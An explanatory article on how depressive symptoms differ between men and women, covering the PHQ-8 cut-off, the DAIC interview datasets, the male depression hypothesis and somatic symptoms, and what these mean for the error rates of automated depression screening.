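# Gender differences in how depression shows itself, and their effect on automated screening

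## Depression, its measurement and automated screening

Depression is a mental illness in which low mood, or a loss of interest in nearly everything, lasts for weeks and interferes with ordinary life. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on clinical speech datasets, cites a World Health Organization estimate that about 280 million people have it, or 3.8% of the world's population. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) describes the illness as underdiagnosed in primary care. Automated screening is meant to find more of the people who go undiagnosed. Software estimates whether someone is depressed from a recording of their speech, a video of their face or something they have written.

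Women are diagnosed with depression about twice as often as men, and depressed men and women report somewhat different symptoms. Screening software trained on their answers and recordings may therefore make more mistakes with one group than with the other. The size of that difference depends partly on how depression is defined and who assesses it.

### The diagnosis

There is still no clinical test for depression, as Kingdon, Rowlands and Stein (2024), in *Clinical Features of Depressive Disorders*, point out, so clinicians go by symptoms. The usual list comes from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reprints the current version, which has nine symptoms. They sort roughly like this:

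- **Mood:** depressed mood for most of the day; much less interest or pleasure in activities.
- **Thought:** feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt; trouble concentrating or deciding; recurrent thoughts of death or suicide.
- **Body:** a marked change in weight or appetite; sleeping too little or too much; restlessness or slowness that other people can see; fatigue.

Researchers call the bodily group somatic symptoms. The boundaries between groups are not strict. Kingdon and colleagues, for instance, class slowness and restlessness as behaviour.

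A major depressive episode requires at least five of the nine symptoms within the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must be a change from how the person was before and must cause significant distress or impairment. The clinician must also rule out drugs, other medical conditions and psychotic disorders as the cause. A past episode of mania excludes a diagnosis of major depressive disorder.

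These rules allow 227 qualifying combinations of symptoms, and two people can both qualify while sharing only one symptom. Men and women could therefore have rather different illnesses on average and still get the same diagnosis. They could also differ in ways the symptom list leaves out. Irritable mood counts only in children and adolescents, and heavy drinking and risk-taking do not count at any age.

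Kingdon and colleagues relay the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler's argument that the diagnostic criteria are a quick and reliable index of depression, and that it is a mistake to equate them with the illness itself. Population surveys give this view some support. The number of people falls smoothly as the number of symptoms rises, with no gap that might mark a natural boundary, so the line clinicians draw is partly a convention.

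### The PHQ-8 and its cut-off

A clinical interview takes time and a trained interviewer, so most screening research uses a short questionnaire, very often the eight-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8). Respondents rate how often each of eight problems has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), giving a total between 0 and 24. The items correspond to eight of the nine DSM symptoms, and the PHQ-9 adds the ninth, thoughts of death or self-harm. According to CamCOPS's *Patient Health Questionnaire 8-item depression scale (PHQ-8)*, part of the manual for a psychiatric assessment tool, people endorse the ninth item so rarely that both versions use the same cut-off of 10.

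Here is one invented respondent:

| PHQ-8 item, in brief | Kind | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | Mood | More than half the days | 2 |
| Feeling down or hopeless | Mood | Several days | 1 |
| Sleeping badly or too much | Body | More than half the days | 2 |
| Tiredness | Body | Nearly every day | 3 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | Body | Several days | 1 |
| Feeling like a failure | Thought | Not at all | 0 |
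| Trouble concentrating | Thought | Several days | 1 |
| Slowness or restlessness | Body | Not at all | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **10** |

This person scores 10 points, just enough to count as depressed. If they had rated their tiredness one step lower, they would have scored 9 and counted as healthy. Six of the ten points come from bodily symptoms.

This respondent would not meet the criteria for major depression. When researchers use the questionnaire to approximate a DSM diagnosis, they generally count only symptoms present on more than half the days. This respondent has three (interest, sleep and tiredness), and the diagnosis needs five. Such cases are common. Kroenke, Strine and colleagues (2009), in *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population*, analysed a telephone survey of 198,678 people in the United States, of whom 17,040 scored 10 or more. By the questionnaire's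 own diagnostic rule, 49.7% of these high scorers had major depression, 23.9% had a milder depressive disorder, 22.8% had low mood or loss of interest without enough other symptoms, and 3.5% showed no sign of depression. No clinician interviewed them, so the study compares two ways of scoring one questionnaire. It still shows that "PHQ-8 of 10 or more" and "major depression" identify different groups of people, whether or not the questionnaire measures men and women alike.

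### The gender gap

*Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) reports that 13.1% of people aged 12 and over in the US government's health survey for August 2021 to August 2023 had depression, based on their PHQ-9 answers. In the same survey, the rate was 16% among females and 10.1% among males, according to HealthDay's *Prevalence of depression increased over last decade*.

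A firmer estimate comes from pooled national surveys of about 1.7 million people in more than 90 countries. The odds of a diagnosis of major depression were 1.95 times as high for women and girls as for men and boys (95% confidence interval 1.88 to 2.03). Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it. If 5% of men are depressed, an odds ratio of 1.95 means that about 9.3% of women are.

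The gap in symptom scores looks much smaller. Across 1.9 million people, the average woman scored 0.27 standard deviations above the average man (d = 0.27). If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man only about 58% of the time. A small gap in scores can still produce a larger gap in diagnoses, because diagnosis picks out people in the upper tail of the distribution, where a small shift of the whole curve makes a large proportional difference. On the same bell-curve assumption, a shift of 0.27 standard deviations would raise a rate of 5% to about 8.5%.

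In these data, the gender gap in depression varies more with age than with any other factor. The odds ratio is already 2.37 at age 12 and peaks at 3.02 between 13 and 15, while the gap in symptom scores peaks at 16 (d = 0.47). Both gaps then shrink and stay roughly level through adulthood, so a study of teenagers and a study of veterans in their forties have quite different base rates.

Deaths by suicide, by contrast, are more common among males. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives the official final figures for 2024 as 38,977 male deaths, a rate of 23.2 per 100,000, and 9,847 female deaths, a rate of 5.7. The CDC's *Suicide Rates Largely Unchanged in 2023, but Still High* (2025) reports that the male rate was three to four times the female rate throughout 2003 to 2023. The difference is smaller worldwide, where males accounted for an estimated 519,000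 of 746,000 suicides in 2021.

Men receive half as many depression diagnoses as women but die by suicide four times as often. Because depression is one of the conditions most often associated with suicide, this is a good reason to check whether the usual measures miss depressed men. However, the figures cannot establish that a great deal of male depression goes uncounted. Not everyone who dies by suicide is depressed, and men tend to use more lethal methods, which would produce a gap in deaths even if depression were equally common.

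### Sex, gender and the people missing from the data

Sex is biological, and gender is a matter of social role and identity. Both could plausibly affect screening. The length of the vocal tract, which shapes the voice, depends mostly on sex, while whether a man will admit to a stranger that he cries depends more on gender.

Datasets rarely allow researchers to separate sex from gender. *The Verbal and Non Verbal Signals of Depression* (2019) describes a single "participant gender" field in the label files of DAIC-WOZ, a US collection of recorded interviews on which much of this research relies. Most studies classify participants as men or women using whatever a field like this records. Researchers cannot use a two-valued field to calculate an error rate for nonbinary people or to tell which participants are transgender. How well screening systems work for either group is largely unknown.

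### From a recording to a flag

Screening systems can use audio, video or written posts. Chen and colleagues, for example, transcribed audio recordings of 1,108 primary care visits.

Software then reduces the material to features, which are numbers that describe it: the pitch of the voice, the length of pauses, the movement of particular facial muscles, the share of negative words. Scherer, Lucas and colleagues (2015), in *Self-reported symptoms of depression and PTSD are associated with reduced vowel space*, give an unusually clear example. Depression can slow a person's movements, including those of the tongue and jaw, so they expected depressed speakers to pronounce their vowels less distinctly. Their software cut speech into 25-millisecond slices, kept those in which the vocal folds were vibrating, and measured the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract in each. It then located the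 speaker's typical "ee", "ah" and "oo" on a graph of the two resonances and calculated the area of the triangle between them. The feature is a ratio:

vowel space ratio = area of the speaker's triangle ÷ area of a reference triangle

The reference triangle depends on the speaker's recorded gender. Calculated from the average resonances that Scherer and colleagues list, the women's triangle is about 50% larger than the men's. Without this correction, a system using the raw area would tend to find signs of depression in healthy men because their triangles are smaller. With it, people who scored as depressed averaged 0.49 and the others 0.55. The difference is statistically reliable, but it is only 0.43 standard deviations, so the groups overlap too much for screening on this feature alone.

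A model combines many features into one output. To train it, engineers supply the features of many people and a label for each, usually whether that person's PHQ total reached 10. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Many newer systems skip the hand-designed features and use a neural network that extracts its own from the audio or the transcript. Some also take gender as an input. The model in *The Verbal and Non Verbal Signals of Depression* appended it to the other features just before the final layers.

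The trained model gives each new person a score, either an estimated PHQ total or something like a probability. The operator chooses a cut-off, and the system flags everyone who scores above it for follow-up. This cut-off is separate from the questionnaire's cut-off of ten points, which determines what the model learns to reproduce. The operator can change the model's cut-off later without retraining the model.

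### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, and a test with the accuracy that CamCOPS quotes for a PHQ-8 cut-off of 10:

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 108 | 196 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 792 | 804 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of depressed people the test flags (88 of 100, or 88%). Specificity is the share of people without depression it does not flag (792 of 900, also 88%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are depressed (88 of 196, or 45%). More than half the flags are false alarms, even though the test looks accurate, because people without depression outnumber depressed people nine to one.

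Positive predictive value therefore rises with the base rate, the share of the group that is depressed. Suppose the US survey's figures, 16% of women and 10.1% of men, were the true rates, and the test had 88% sensitivity and specificity for both. A flag would then be correct 58% of the time for women and 45% of the time for men, a difference due only to the base rates.

Machine learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", and often combine them into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 0.59 for the table above. F1 does not count the 792 people correctly screened as negative. Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with depression gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Chen and colleagues reached an area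 of 0.675 using only the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) that each patient spoke.

### The DAIC interviews

*The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) introduced the DAIC collection. Datasets derived from it are still standard benchmarks. *EviDep* (2026), for example, tests a new model on two of them.

Scherer and colleagues report that the University of Southern California team recorded 253 people, all listed as male or female and nearly three quarters of them men. The team recruited veterans at a facility in Long Beach and members of the public through Craigslist. One advertisement sought people with a past diagnosis of depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or brain injury, and another sought anyone aged 18 to 65. Participants first spent 30 to 60 minutes alone at a computer filling in questionnaires.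 These included the PHQ-9 without its item on suicidal thoughts, which the university's ethics board did not allow.

Each participant then put on a headset microphone and sat facing a large screen, where an animated interviewer called Ellie made small talk about Los Angeles before asking personal questions. These ranged from what puts the person in a good mood to whether they have disturbing thoughts. The conversations averaged just under 19 minutes. Participants then completed a few more questionnaires and received $35.

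Fifty-four percent of them reported a past diagnosis of depression, but only 47 people (18.6%) met the study's criteria for depression at the time, which were stricter than a score of 10 alone. Their depression and PTSD scores were also strongly correlated (0.81), so a model that learns to detect depression in such recordings may partly be detecting PTSD.

DAIC-WOZ is the part of the collection in which a hidden person controlled Ellie, a set-up known as "Wizard of Oz". It holds 189 interviews of 7 to 33 minutes, with audio, transcripts and facial measurements, but no raw video because that would identify people (*Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification*, 2024). The label is whether a participant scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, so the task is to predict a screening result, not an independent diagnosis (*Explainable Multimodal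 Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization*, 2025).

The training portion has only 107 people, 30 of them depressed, and the development portion, on which many papers report their results, has only 35, 12 of them depressed, according to *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression* (2022). One more or one fewer correct flag among those 12 changes sensitivity by about eight percentage points, and by more when sensitivity is calculated separately for men and women.

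The extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 participants and about 73 hours of recordings. Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, split it into 163 people for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing, with similar distributions of age, gender and PHQ-8 scores in each group. A human controlled Ellie in some of the training and development interviews, and she was fully automatic in the others. She was automatic in all 56 test interviews, because the organisers wanted to know how well depression scoring works when no human steers the conversation.

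## Mood and externalising symptoms in depressed men and women

The PHQ-8 has no items on anger, heavy drinking or recklessness, which researchers call externalising symptoms because the person turns distress outward. Psychiatrists have debated since the 1990s whether many depressed men show their illness mainly through these symptoms. If they do, a model trained on PHQ-8 labels learns to classify those men as healthy.

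### How far apart the groups are

The broadest comparison is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Cavanagh, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Differences in the expression of symptoms in men versus women with depression*, combined 32 studies with 108,260 participants. Some came from clinics and some from the general population, and their main problem was depression without mania. Cavanagh and colleagues ran a separate analysis for each of 26 symptoms and reported these differences:

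| Symptom | Higher in | Hedges's g (95% interval) | Overlap of the two groups | Chance that a random member of the higher group outscores one of the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking or poor impulse control | Men | 0.58 (0.47 to 0.69) | 77% | 66% |
| Alcohol or drug misuse | Men | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.42) | 90% | 57% |
| Depressed mood | Women | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.33) | 92% | 56% |
| Appetite or weight change | Women | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28) | 92% | 56% |
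| Sleep disturbance | Women | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) | 96% | 53% |

Hedges's g is the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations so that researchers can pool studies that used different scales:

g = J × (men's average − women's average) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation combines the spread within each group, giving the larger group more weight. J corrects for small samples and is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of people. It is 0.98 for a study of 40 people and almost 1 for a study of thousands. When women score higher, g is negative, but the table leaves out the minus sign.

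The last two columns follow from g if the scores in both groups form bell curves of equal width. For risk-taking, which has the largest difference, setting the women's average at 0 and the men's at 0.58 means the curves cross halfway between, at 0.29. The area they share is 2 × Φ(−0.29) = 2 × 0.386, or 77%, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. About 28% of depressed women would take more risks than the average depressed man. Someone guessing a patient's gender from this score alone would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

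Differences of this size matter more at the extremes, as with the gender gap in diagnoses. Suppose a clinic counts risk-taking as serious only above a level that 10% of depressed women exceed. On the same assumptions, 24% of depressed men would exceed it. The difference in depressed mood is much smaller. On a questionnaire item scored from 0 to 3, with a standard deviation of about one point, a g of 0.20 is about a fifth of a point, which would change the result only for people already close to the cut-off.

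These studies included only people who met some accepted standard for depression. They probably left out men who drink and pick fights but never report low mood, so the pooled figures can't show how many such men there are.

The gap may also have nothing to do with depression, because men in general drink more and take more risks than women. To show that depression takes a different form in men, researchers would have to find a wider gap between depressed men and women than between healthy men and women. If healthy men exceeded healthy women by 0.58 standard deviations, depression would have added nothing to the gap, and a model that treated recklessness as a sign of depression would mostly produce false positives among healthy men.

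### Brothers and sisters

Depressed men and women may also differ in age, upbringing or income, any of which could affect their symptoms. Comparing brothers with sisters removes much of this problem. For a 2002 study, Khan and colleagues interviewed 1,404 American male-female twin pairs and selected the 201 pairs in which both twins had had major depression. Different interviewers questioned the two twins in each pair about the symptoms of their worst episode. The sisters more often reported fatigue, oversleeping and slowness, and the brothers more often reported insomnia and agitation, all of which are bodily symptoms. Khan and colleagues found no reliable difference in mood or thought.

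Middeldorp, Wray and colleagues (2006), in *Sex differences in symptoms of depression in unrelated individuals*, tried to repeat the result with Dutch and Australian families. They compared 173 unrelated depressed men with 403 unrelated depressed women, and then compared depressed brothers with their depressed sisters. The paper's text gives 130 such pairs, but its percentages fit 65 pairs, or 130 people. These are the shares who reported each mood or thought symptom in a diagnostic interview:

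| Symptom | Unrelated men | Unrelated women | Brothers | Sisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad mood | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Loss of interest | 80% | 81% | 82% | 74% |
| Guilt | 49% | 41% | 48% | 48% |
| Poor concentration | 96% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Thoughts of death | 55% | 59% | 55% | 66% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and men and women had the same average number of symptoms, just under seven. Middeldorp and colleagues also did not find the bodily differences that Khan and colleagues had reported. They concluded that the similarities "far outweigh the differences".

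That conclusion is compatible with the meta-analysis. A diagnostic interview records only whether a symptom is present, and nearly everyone diagnosed with depression has a sad mood, so the interview would miss a small difference in how sad people are. The sibling comparison also had only 65 pairs, so even the 11-point gap in thoughts of death could easily be chance.

A third family study, *Sex differences in symptom patterns of recurrent major depression in siblings* (2008), did find that several aspects of depressed mood were more frequent in women with recurrent depression than in men. The women also had their first episode earlier, at an average age of 23.0 compared with 25.5 for the men. People with recurrent depression are a more severely ill group than the twins, which may partly explain why the findings differ.

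The two twin studies are good evidence that men and women who meet the usual criteria for depression have similar moods and thoughts. But they covered only the symptoms in the diagnostic manual and did not measure anger, drinking or risk-taking.

### The male depression hypothesis

In the early 1980s, a programme on the Swedish island of Gotland trained doctors to recognise and treat depression. Suicides among women fell significantly while suicides among men hardly changed, as *Validation of a gender-specific binary depression screening version (GIDS-15)* (2025) recounts. One explanation was that the doctors had learned to recognise depression as it appears in women. Depressed men may also have stayed away from the doctor, or the difference may have been chance, since fewer than 60,000 people lived on Gotland and the yearly numbers were small. The result led researchers to look for a kind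 of depression that the standard descriptions leave out.

*New directions in male-tailored psychotherapy for depression* (Eggenberger, Ehlert and Walther, 2023) sets out a theory of why depression looks different in some men. According to this theory, boys learn through approval and punishment that men should be strong, in control and emotionally inexpressive. Sadness, feelings of worthlessness and asking for help all break these rules. Some depressed men therefore avoid or mask such feelings and show their distress in ways the rules permit, such as anger, drinking or taking risks. Doctors and questionnaires that focus on sadness then miss these men. The theory holds that this pattern depends on how strongly a man holds traditional beliefs about masculinity, so many depressed men should not show it.

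Eggenberger and colleagues ran an online experiment that bears on the mechanism. They gave 152 psychologically distressed men one of two sets of information about depression. One was standard, and the other also explained how men learn gender norms and how these norms can affect their symptoms. Men who received the second set reported a larger drop in negative feelings and shame, and there were signs of a shift from externalising symptoms towards conventional ones.

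If that shift is real, what distressed men report depends partly on what they think men are allowed to feel. Reading about depression is more likely to change what someone notices or admits than to change the illness. The trial included no women, so nobody knows whether similar material would have changed their answers too.

The theory also offers an explanation for male suicide. Eggenberger and colleagues cite a study in which men with strongly traditional beliefs were more than twice as likely to die by suicide as other men, and less likely to have told anyone they were thinking of it. They add that it is unclear whether the beliefs themselves or the behaviour that goes with them raises the risk. Neither explanation requires a distinct male form of depression.

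### What happens when anger and drinking count

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from Martin, Neighbors and Griffith (2013), in *The Experience of Symptoms of Depression in Men vs Women*. They asked whether the gender gap in depression would remain if depression were defined more broadly. Using data from the National Comorbidity Survey Replication, a nationally representative survey of mental disorders among US adults, they built two new scales from existing survey questions.

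The Male Symptoms Scale had eight items: irritability, anger attacks or aggression, sleep disturbance, alcohol or drug abuse, risk-taking, hyperactivity, stress and loss of interest. The Gender Inclusive Depression Scale combined these with six conventional symptoms, among them sad mood and tiredness. PsychiatryOnline's *Do Men Experience Depression Differently From Women?* (2013) gives the results:

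| Scale | Men who qualified as depressed | Women who qualified as depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Male Symptoms Scale | 26.3% | 21.9% |
| Gender Inclusive Depression Scale | 30.6% | 33.3% |

On the first scale, depression was more common in men than in women, the reverse of the usual gap. On the second, inclusive scale, women's odds of depression were only 1.13 times men's, compared with 1.95 times for ordinary diagnoses in the pooled national surveys.

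The answers to individual questions fit the hypothesis less well. As predicted, men reported more anger attacks or aggression, more substance abuse and more risk-taking. But women reported more irritability, stress, sleep problems and loss of interest, which make up half the items on the Male Symptoms Scale.

The inclusive scale also classifies nearly a third of adults as depressed. Its rates are about three times as high for men, and twice as high for women, as those in the US health survey that used the PHQ-9. The surveys differ in date and method, so the comparison is rough, but such a high total probably includes many people who are not depressed.

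A more basic difficulty is that adding any problem that is more common in men to the definition of depression will shrink the gap, even if the problem has nothing to do with depression. Suppose 10% of men and 20% of women are depressed, 15% of men and 5% of women have a drinking problem, and the two conditions are unrelated. The share of men with at least one of them is 1 − (0.90 × 0.85), or 23.5%. For women it is 1 − (0.80 × 0.95), or 24%. The gap almost disappears, even though the ordinary definition missed nobody.

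Darrel Regier, then research director of the American Psychiatric Association, made a related objection in the PsychiatryOnline article. He said that Martin and colleagues "simply assert that these externalizing symptoms are male equivalents of depression". He argued that the same figures would appear if women had more depression and men had more of other disorders, such as substance use disorders, antisocial personality disorder and intermittent explosive disorder, which is marked by sudden outbursts of aggression.

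The survey results therefore show how much the gender gap depends on the definition of depression. Choosing the right definition requires other evidence, starting with whether these symptoms differ at all between depressed men and women.

### The same symptoms in women

von Zimmermann, Weinland and colleagues (2026), in *Masculine depression and acute mental health burden*, tested this with hospital patients in Erlangen, Germany. All of them had a moderate or severe depressive episode, in some cases as part of bipolar disorder. They filled in the Male Depression Risk Scale, whose 22 items cover anger and aggression, alcohol, drugs, risk-taking, emotional suppression and bodily complaints. Average scores can run from 0 to 7. The median was 1.60 among the 91 men and 1.80 among the 72 women, a difference well within chance (p = 0.91). On a scale that its designers meant to pick up depression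 in men, depressed men scored no higher than depressed women.

This is strong evidence against treating the whole set of symptoms as typically male, but it does not rule out a smaller difference. In 13 statistical models that each adjusted for age, the severity of conventional depression and one further measure, men always scored higher, by 0.14 to 0.35 points, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Equal totals could also result from men scoring higher on drinking and women scoring higher on bodily complaints. Finally, the hypothesis is mainly about men who avoid psychiatrists, and they are the least likely to be in a psychiatric ward.

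Patients with high scores were on average about nine years younger and more severely depressed than low scorers of the same sex. They also reported more anger and hostility, bodily distress and suspicious thoughts, even after adjustment for age, sex and depression severity. Von Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that these links differed between men and women. They conclude that high scores on the scale reflect a profile that either sex can have, so they question the name "masculine depression".

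One small study points the other way. Streb, Ruppel and colleagues (2021), in *Gender-Specific Differences in Depressive Behavior Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, surveyed patients in secure hospitals in Bavaria, most of whom had a substance use disorder. They matched 21 women with 21 men of similar age and similar scores on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. The women reported as much aggression, drinking and risky behaviour as the men. In the men, however, these behaviours tended to go with depression:

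| Correlation with the Beck depression score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Alcohol | 0.49 | −0.29 |
| Risky behaviour | 0.34 | −0.08 |
| Conventional depressive symptoms on the second questionnaire | 0.73 | 0.07 |

Streb and colleagues read the first three rows as support for the hypothesis, since aggression and drinking seem to signal depression only in men. Of those three differences, only the one for alcohol was statistically significant. The last row casts doubt on the whole comparison, because two measures of conventional depression should agree, and among the women they hardly did.

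The reason may be that the second questionnaire covered the six months before admission, whereas the Beck inventory covers the present. If the women's mood had changed more than the men's since admission, all the women's correlations would be weaker, whatever form their depression took.

In the same study, men who had previously attempted suicide scored higher than other men on the questionnaire that includes externalising behaviour, but not on the Beck inventory. The pattern was reversed among women. Only six of the men had attempted suicide, so the finding justifies a larger study but not yet a change to screening programmes.

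### Symptom, coping or separate disorder

A depressed man's heavy drinking could be a symptom of depression, as insomnia is, a way of dealing with the depression, or a separate problem with its own causes and course. In the subtitle of *Men's Depression, Externalizing, and DSM-5-TR*, Rice, Seidler and colleagues (2022) ask whether such signs are primary or co-occurring.

Not all supporters of the hypothesis consider externalising behaviours symptoms of a depressive disorder. Streb and colleagues explicitly say they are not, and regard them as coping strategies that can still serve as clues. This claim is more modest than the one Regier attacked, and easier to defend. A behaviour can be a clue without being part of the illness, as long as it is more common among depressed men than among other men. A clinician who notices it can then ask about mood.

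Treatment samples fit the idea of separate disorders fairly well. *Gender Differences in Depression Symptoms in Treatment-Seeking Adults* (Marcus, Kerber and colleagues, 2008) compared men and women in STAR*D, a large US study of depression treatments. Anxiety disorders were more common among the women, and alcohol and drug problems were more common among the men. SWHR's *C2A Depression Dashboard 2025* (Society for Women's Health Research, 2025) describes the same pattern in depressed people generally. A clinician can diagnose a man who has this combination with depression and a substance use disorder, without needing a separate male type of depression.

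The pattern is already present in children and adolescents. *Sex differences in pediatric major depressive episodes* (Apicella, Andracchio and colleagues, 2025) examined 382 currently depressed patients aged 6 to 18 at a children's hospital in Rome. The girls were more often severely depressed (41.5% against 26.0%), and frequent weeping was one of the symptoms that best distinguished them from the boys. Conduct problems were more typical of boys, and 20% of the boys had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or a behaviour disorder, compared with 8.9% of the girls. Substance use did not differ reliably between the sexes at these ages.

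On average, parents dated the boys' first psychiatric symptom of any kind to age 6 and their first sign of a mood disorder to age 11. The gap was almost as long in girls. A behaviour problem that begins years before a depression can hardly be masking it, although it may well get worse once the depression starts.

The specialist hospital received mainly moderate and severe cases. Among these patients, girls were also more likely than boys to have attempted suicide (29.4% against 13.0%), whereas among adults, men are more likely to die by suicide.

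The highest scores on the Male Depression Risk Scale among the Erlangen patients are harder to interpret. In the lower half of the scale, higher scores went with more severe conventional depression (a correlation of 0.50). In the upper half, they went only with anger and hostility. *Masculine depression and its problem behaviors* (2023), an earlier paper on the same patients, suggests that people with this profile report their conventional symptoms unreliably, and that doctors may have overlooked substance use disorders among them.

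The first explanation fits the male depression hypothesis and the second fits Regier's. The patients' own answers cannot show which is right, because the dispute is about whether those answers are accurate. How far men under-report their symptoms is an issue for questionnaires in general, so a later section covers it.

Better evidence, according to Regier, would follow the approach of the DSM-5 committee, which had grouped disorders by what comes before them, what accompanies them and what they predict. For drinking or aggression, that would mean checking whether the behaviour begins or worsens with a depressive episode, runs in the same families as depression and eases when the depression does. A single survey cannot establish the timing. A symptom also has to be a change for the person, so a man's twenty-year habit of heavy drinking would not by itself count as one.

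Irritability comes closest to passing these tests. *Irritability in Adult Depression and Anxiety* describes a large, replicated analysis of outpatients in treatment for major depression. Each additional standard deviation of reduction in irritability over the first four weeks on an antidepressant was associated with a 1.73-fold higher likelihood of remission, after accounting for change in the depression score. This is good reason to think irritability is part of adult depression. But it is a poor candidate for a specifically male symptom, because women reported more of it than men in the survey Martin and colleagues used.

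Depressed men report more drinking and risk-taking than depressed women, but the evidence that these are symptoms of depression is weak. The evidence on anger is mixed. Men reported more outbursts in the US survey, and *Irritability in Adult Depression and Anxiety* cites research in which an angry temperament predicted depressive symptoms in men. But the women in the Bavarian hospitals were at least as aggressive as the men.

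A single "externalising" score can mislead because the symptoms follow such different patterns. Kuehner (2017), in *Why is depression more common among women than among men?*, recommends studying men and women across the whole range of inward and outward disorders to see whether a given cause leads to depression in particular or to mental illness in general. Cavanagh (2017), the meta-analysis's first author, writes in the doctoral thesis *Gender-specific symptomatology in depression* that it remains unclear which symptoms accurately identify depression in men.

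### The manuals

In 2022, the American Psychiatric Association added a passage on sex and gender to its revised manual, the DSM-5-TR. Pellowski, Wiessner and colleagues (2025) summarise the passage in *Further Validation Study of the Gender-Specific Binary Depression Screening Version (GIDS-15)*. Depressed women tend to report disturbed appetite and sleep, and interpersonal sensitivity. Depressed men tend towards unhelpful ways of coping and solving problems, such as substance use, risk-taking and poor impulse control.

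The passage describes tendencies and does not change the diagnostic criteria. Pellowski and colleagues also criticise it for citing findings selectively. Its wording is closer to the coping account than to the idea of a male form of depression, and is reasonably proportionate to the evidence as long as clinicians remember how much depressed men and women overlap.

The World Health Organization's current classification, the ICD-11, describes irritability as a form that the mood disturbance in depression can take in adults as well as in the young. If a man has been irritable, exhausted and sleepless for a month but denies feeling sad, a clinician using the ICD-11 therefore has reason to consider depression. Under the American criteria, he can qualify for the diagnosis only if he has also lost interest in most of what he does.

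## Bodily symptoms of depression in men and women

Four of the eight PHQ-8 items concern the body (sleep, tiredness, appetite, and slowed or restless movement), and they can contribute 12 of the 24 points. If women have more of these symptoms than equally sad men, or report them more readily, they will reach the cut-off of 10 more easily. A model trained on PHQ-8 labels will then learn to flag women more often.

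### Symptom by symptom

Delisle, Beck and colleagues (2012), in *Revisiting Gender Differences in Somatic Symptoms of Depression*, made an unusually careful comparison. They took outpatients with major depression in New Jersey and Pennsylvania and matched 470 men with 470 women who had the same score on the 14 mood and thought items of the Beck Depression Inventory. Any gap in bodily symptoms that remains after this matching can't be due to the women being sadder. *Network structure of common mental health problems and life satisfaction* (2025) reports PHQ answers from a general Japanese sample, without matching. Both questionnaires score each item from 0 to 3, though the wording differs:

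| Average score | US patients: women | US patients: men | Japan: women | Japan: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Tiredness | 1.72 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Appetite | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Sum of the three | 4.76 | 4.23 | 3.06 | 2.41 |

Women scored about half a point higher than men in the first sample and two thirds of a point higher in the second. Appetite accounts for about half of each gap, and the meta-analysis by Cavanagh and colleagues also found a larger sex difference in appetite than in sleep. *Sex differences in symptom patterns of recurrent major depression in siblings* reported that sisters had 2.19 times the odds of increased appetite that brothers had, and 1.38 times the odds of reduced appetite. But Khan and colleagues found no sex difference in appetite or weight among the depressed twins they studied.

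The evidence on **sleep** is contradictory. In Khan's study, sisters more often overslept and brothers more often lay awake. In the sibling study, women overslept more often than men, but the difference was borderline (odds ratio 1.37, p = 0.055). *Sex differences in the clinical characteristics and brain gray matter volume alterations* reports that early waking was more common in 53 depressed women than in 29 depressed men. *Sleep Disturbance in Adjustment Disorder and Depressive Episode*, a study of 370 patients, reports no gender difference in any pattern of disturbed sleep. Half of those patients had an adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event, so the study is a less direct test of gender differences in depression.

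**Fatigue** is more consistently higher in women. Among Delisle's patients, women scored about a quarter of a point higher than men on both tiredness and loss of energy. In *Sex Differences in the Peripheral Immune System in Patients with Depression*, depressed men and women had similar total severity, but the women scored higher on lassitude (difficulty starting everyday activities). Apicella and colleagues found more fatigue in girls than in boys. The Dutch and Australian family study is the main exception.

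**Pain** is not a diagnostic criterion for depression, and the PHQ-8 has no item for it. *Analysis of Features Selected by a Deep Learning Model*, which uses data from two US treatment trials, reports that aches and pains bothered depressed women more than depressed men. Some of this difference exists without depression. According to *Psychometric evaluation and community norms of the Somatic Symptom Scale-8* (2026), women in the general German population scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than men on headaches but hardly differed from them on back or limb pain.

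Apicella and colleagues found more motor activity in boys than in girls. This fits the twin study, in which brothers were more agitated than their sisters, but ADHD could explain some of the difference Apicella and colleagues found. The twins also showed a gender difference in slowed movement, but the 82 patients in the study of early waking did not.

### Silverstein's "somatic depression"

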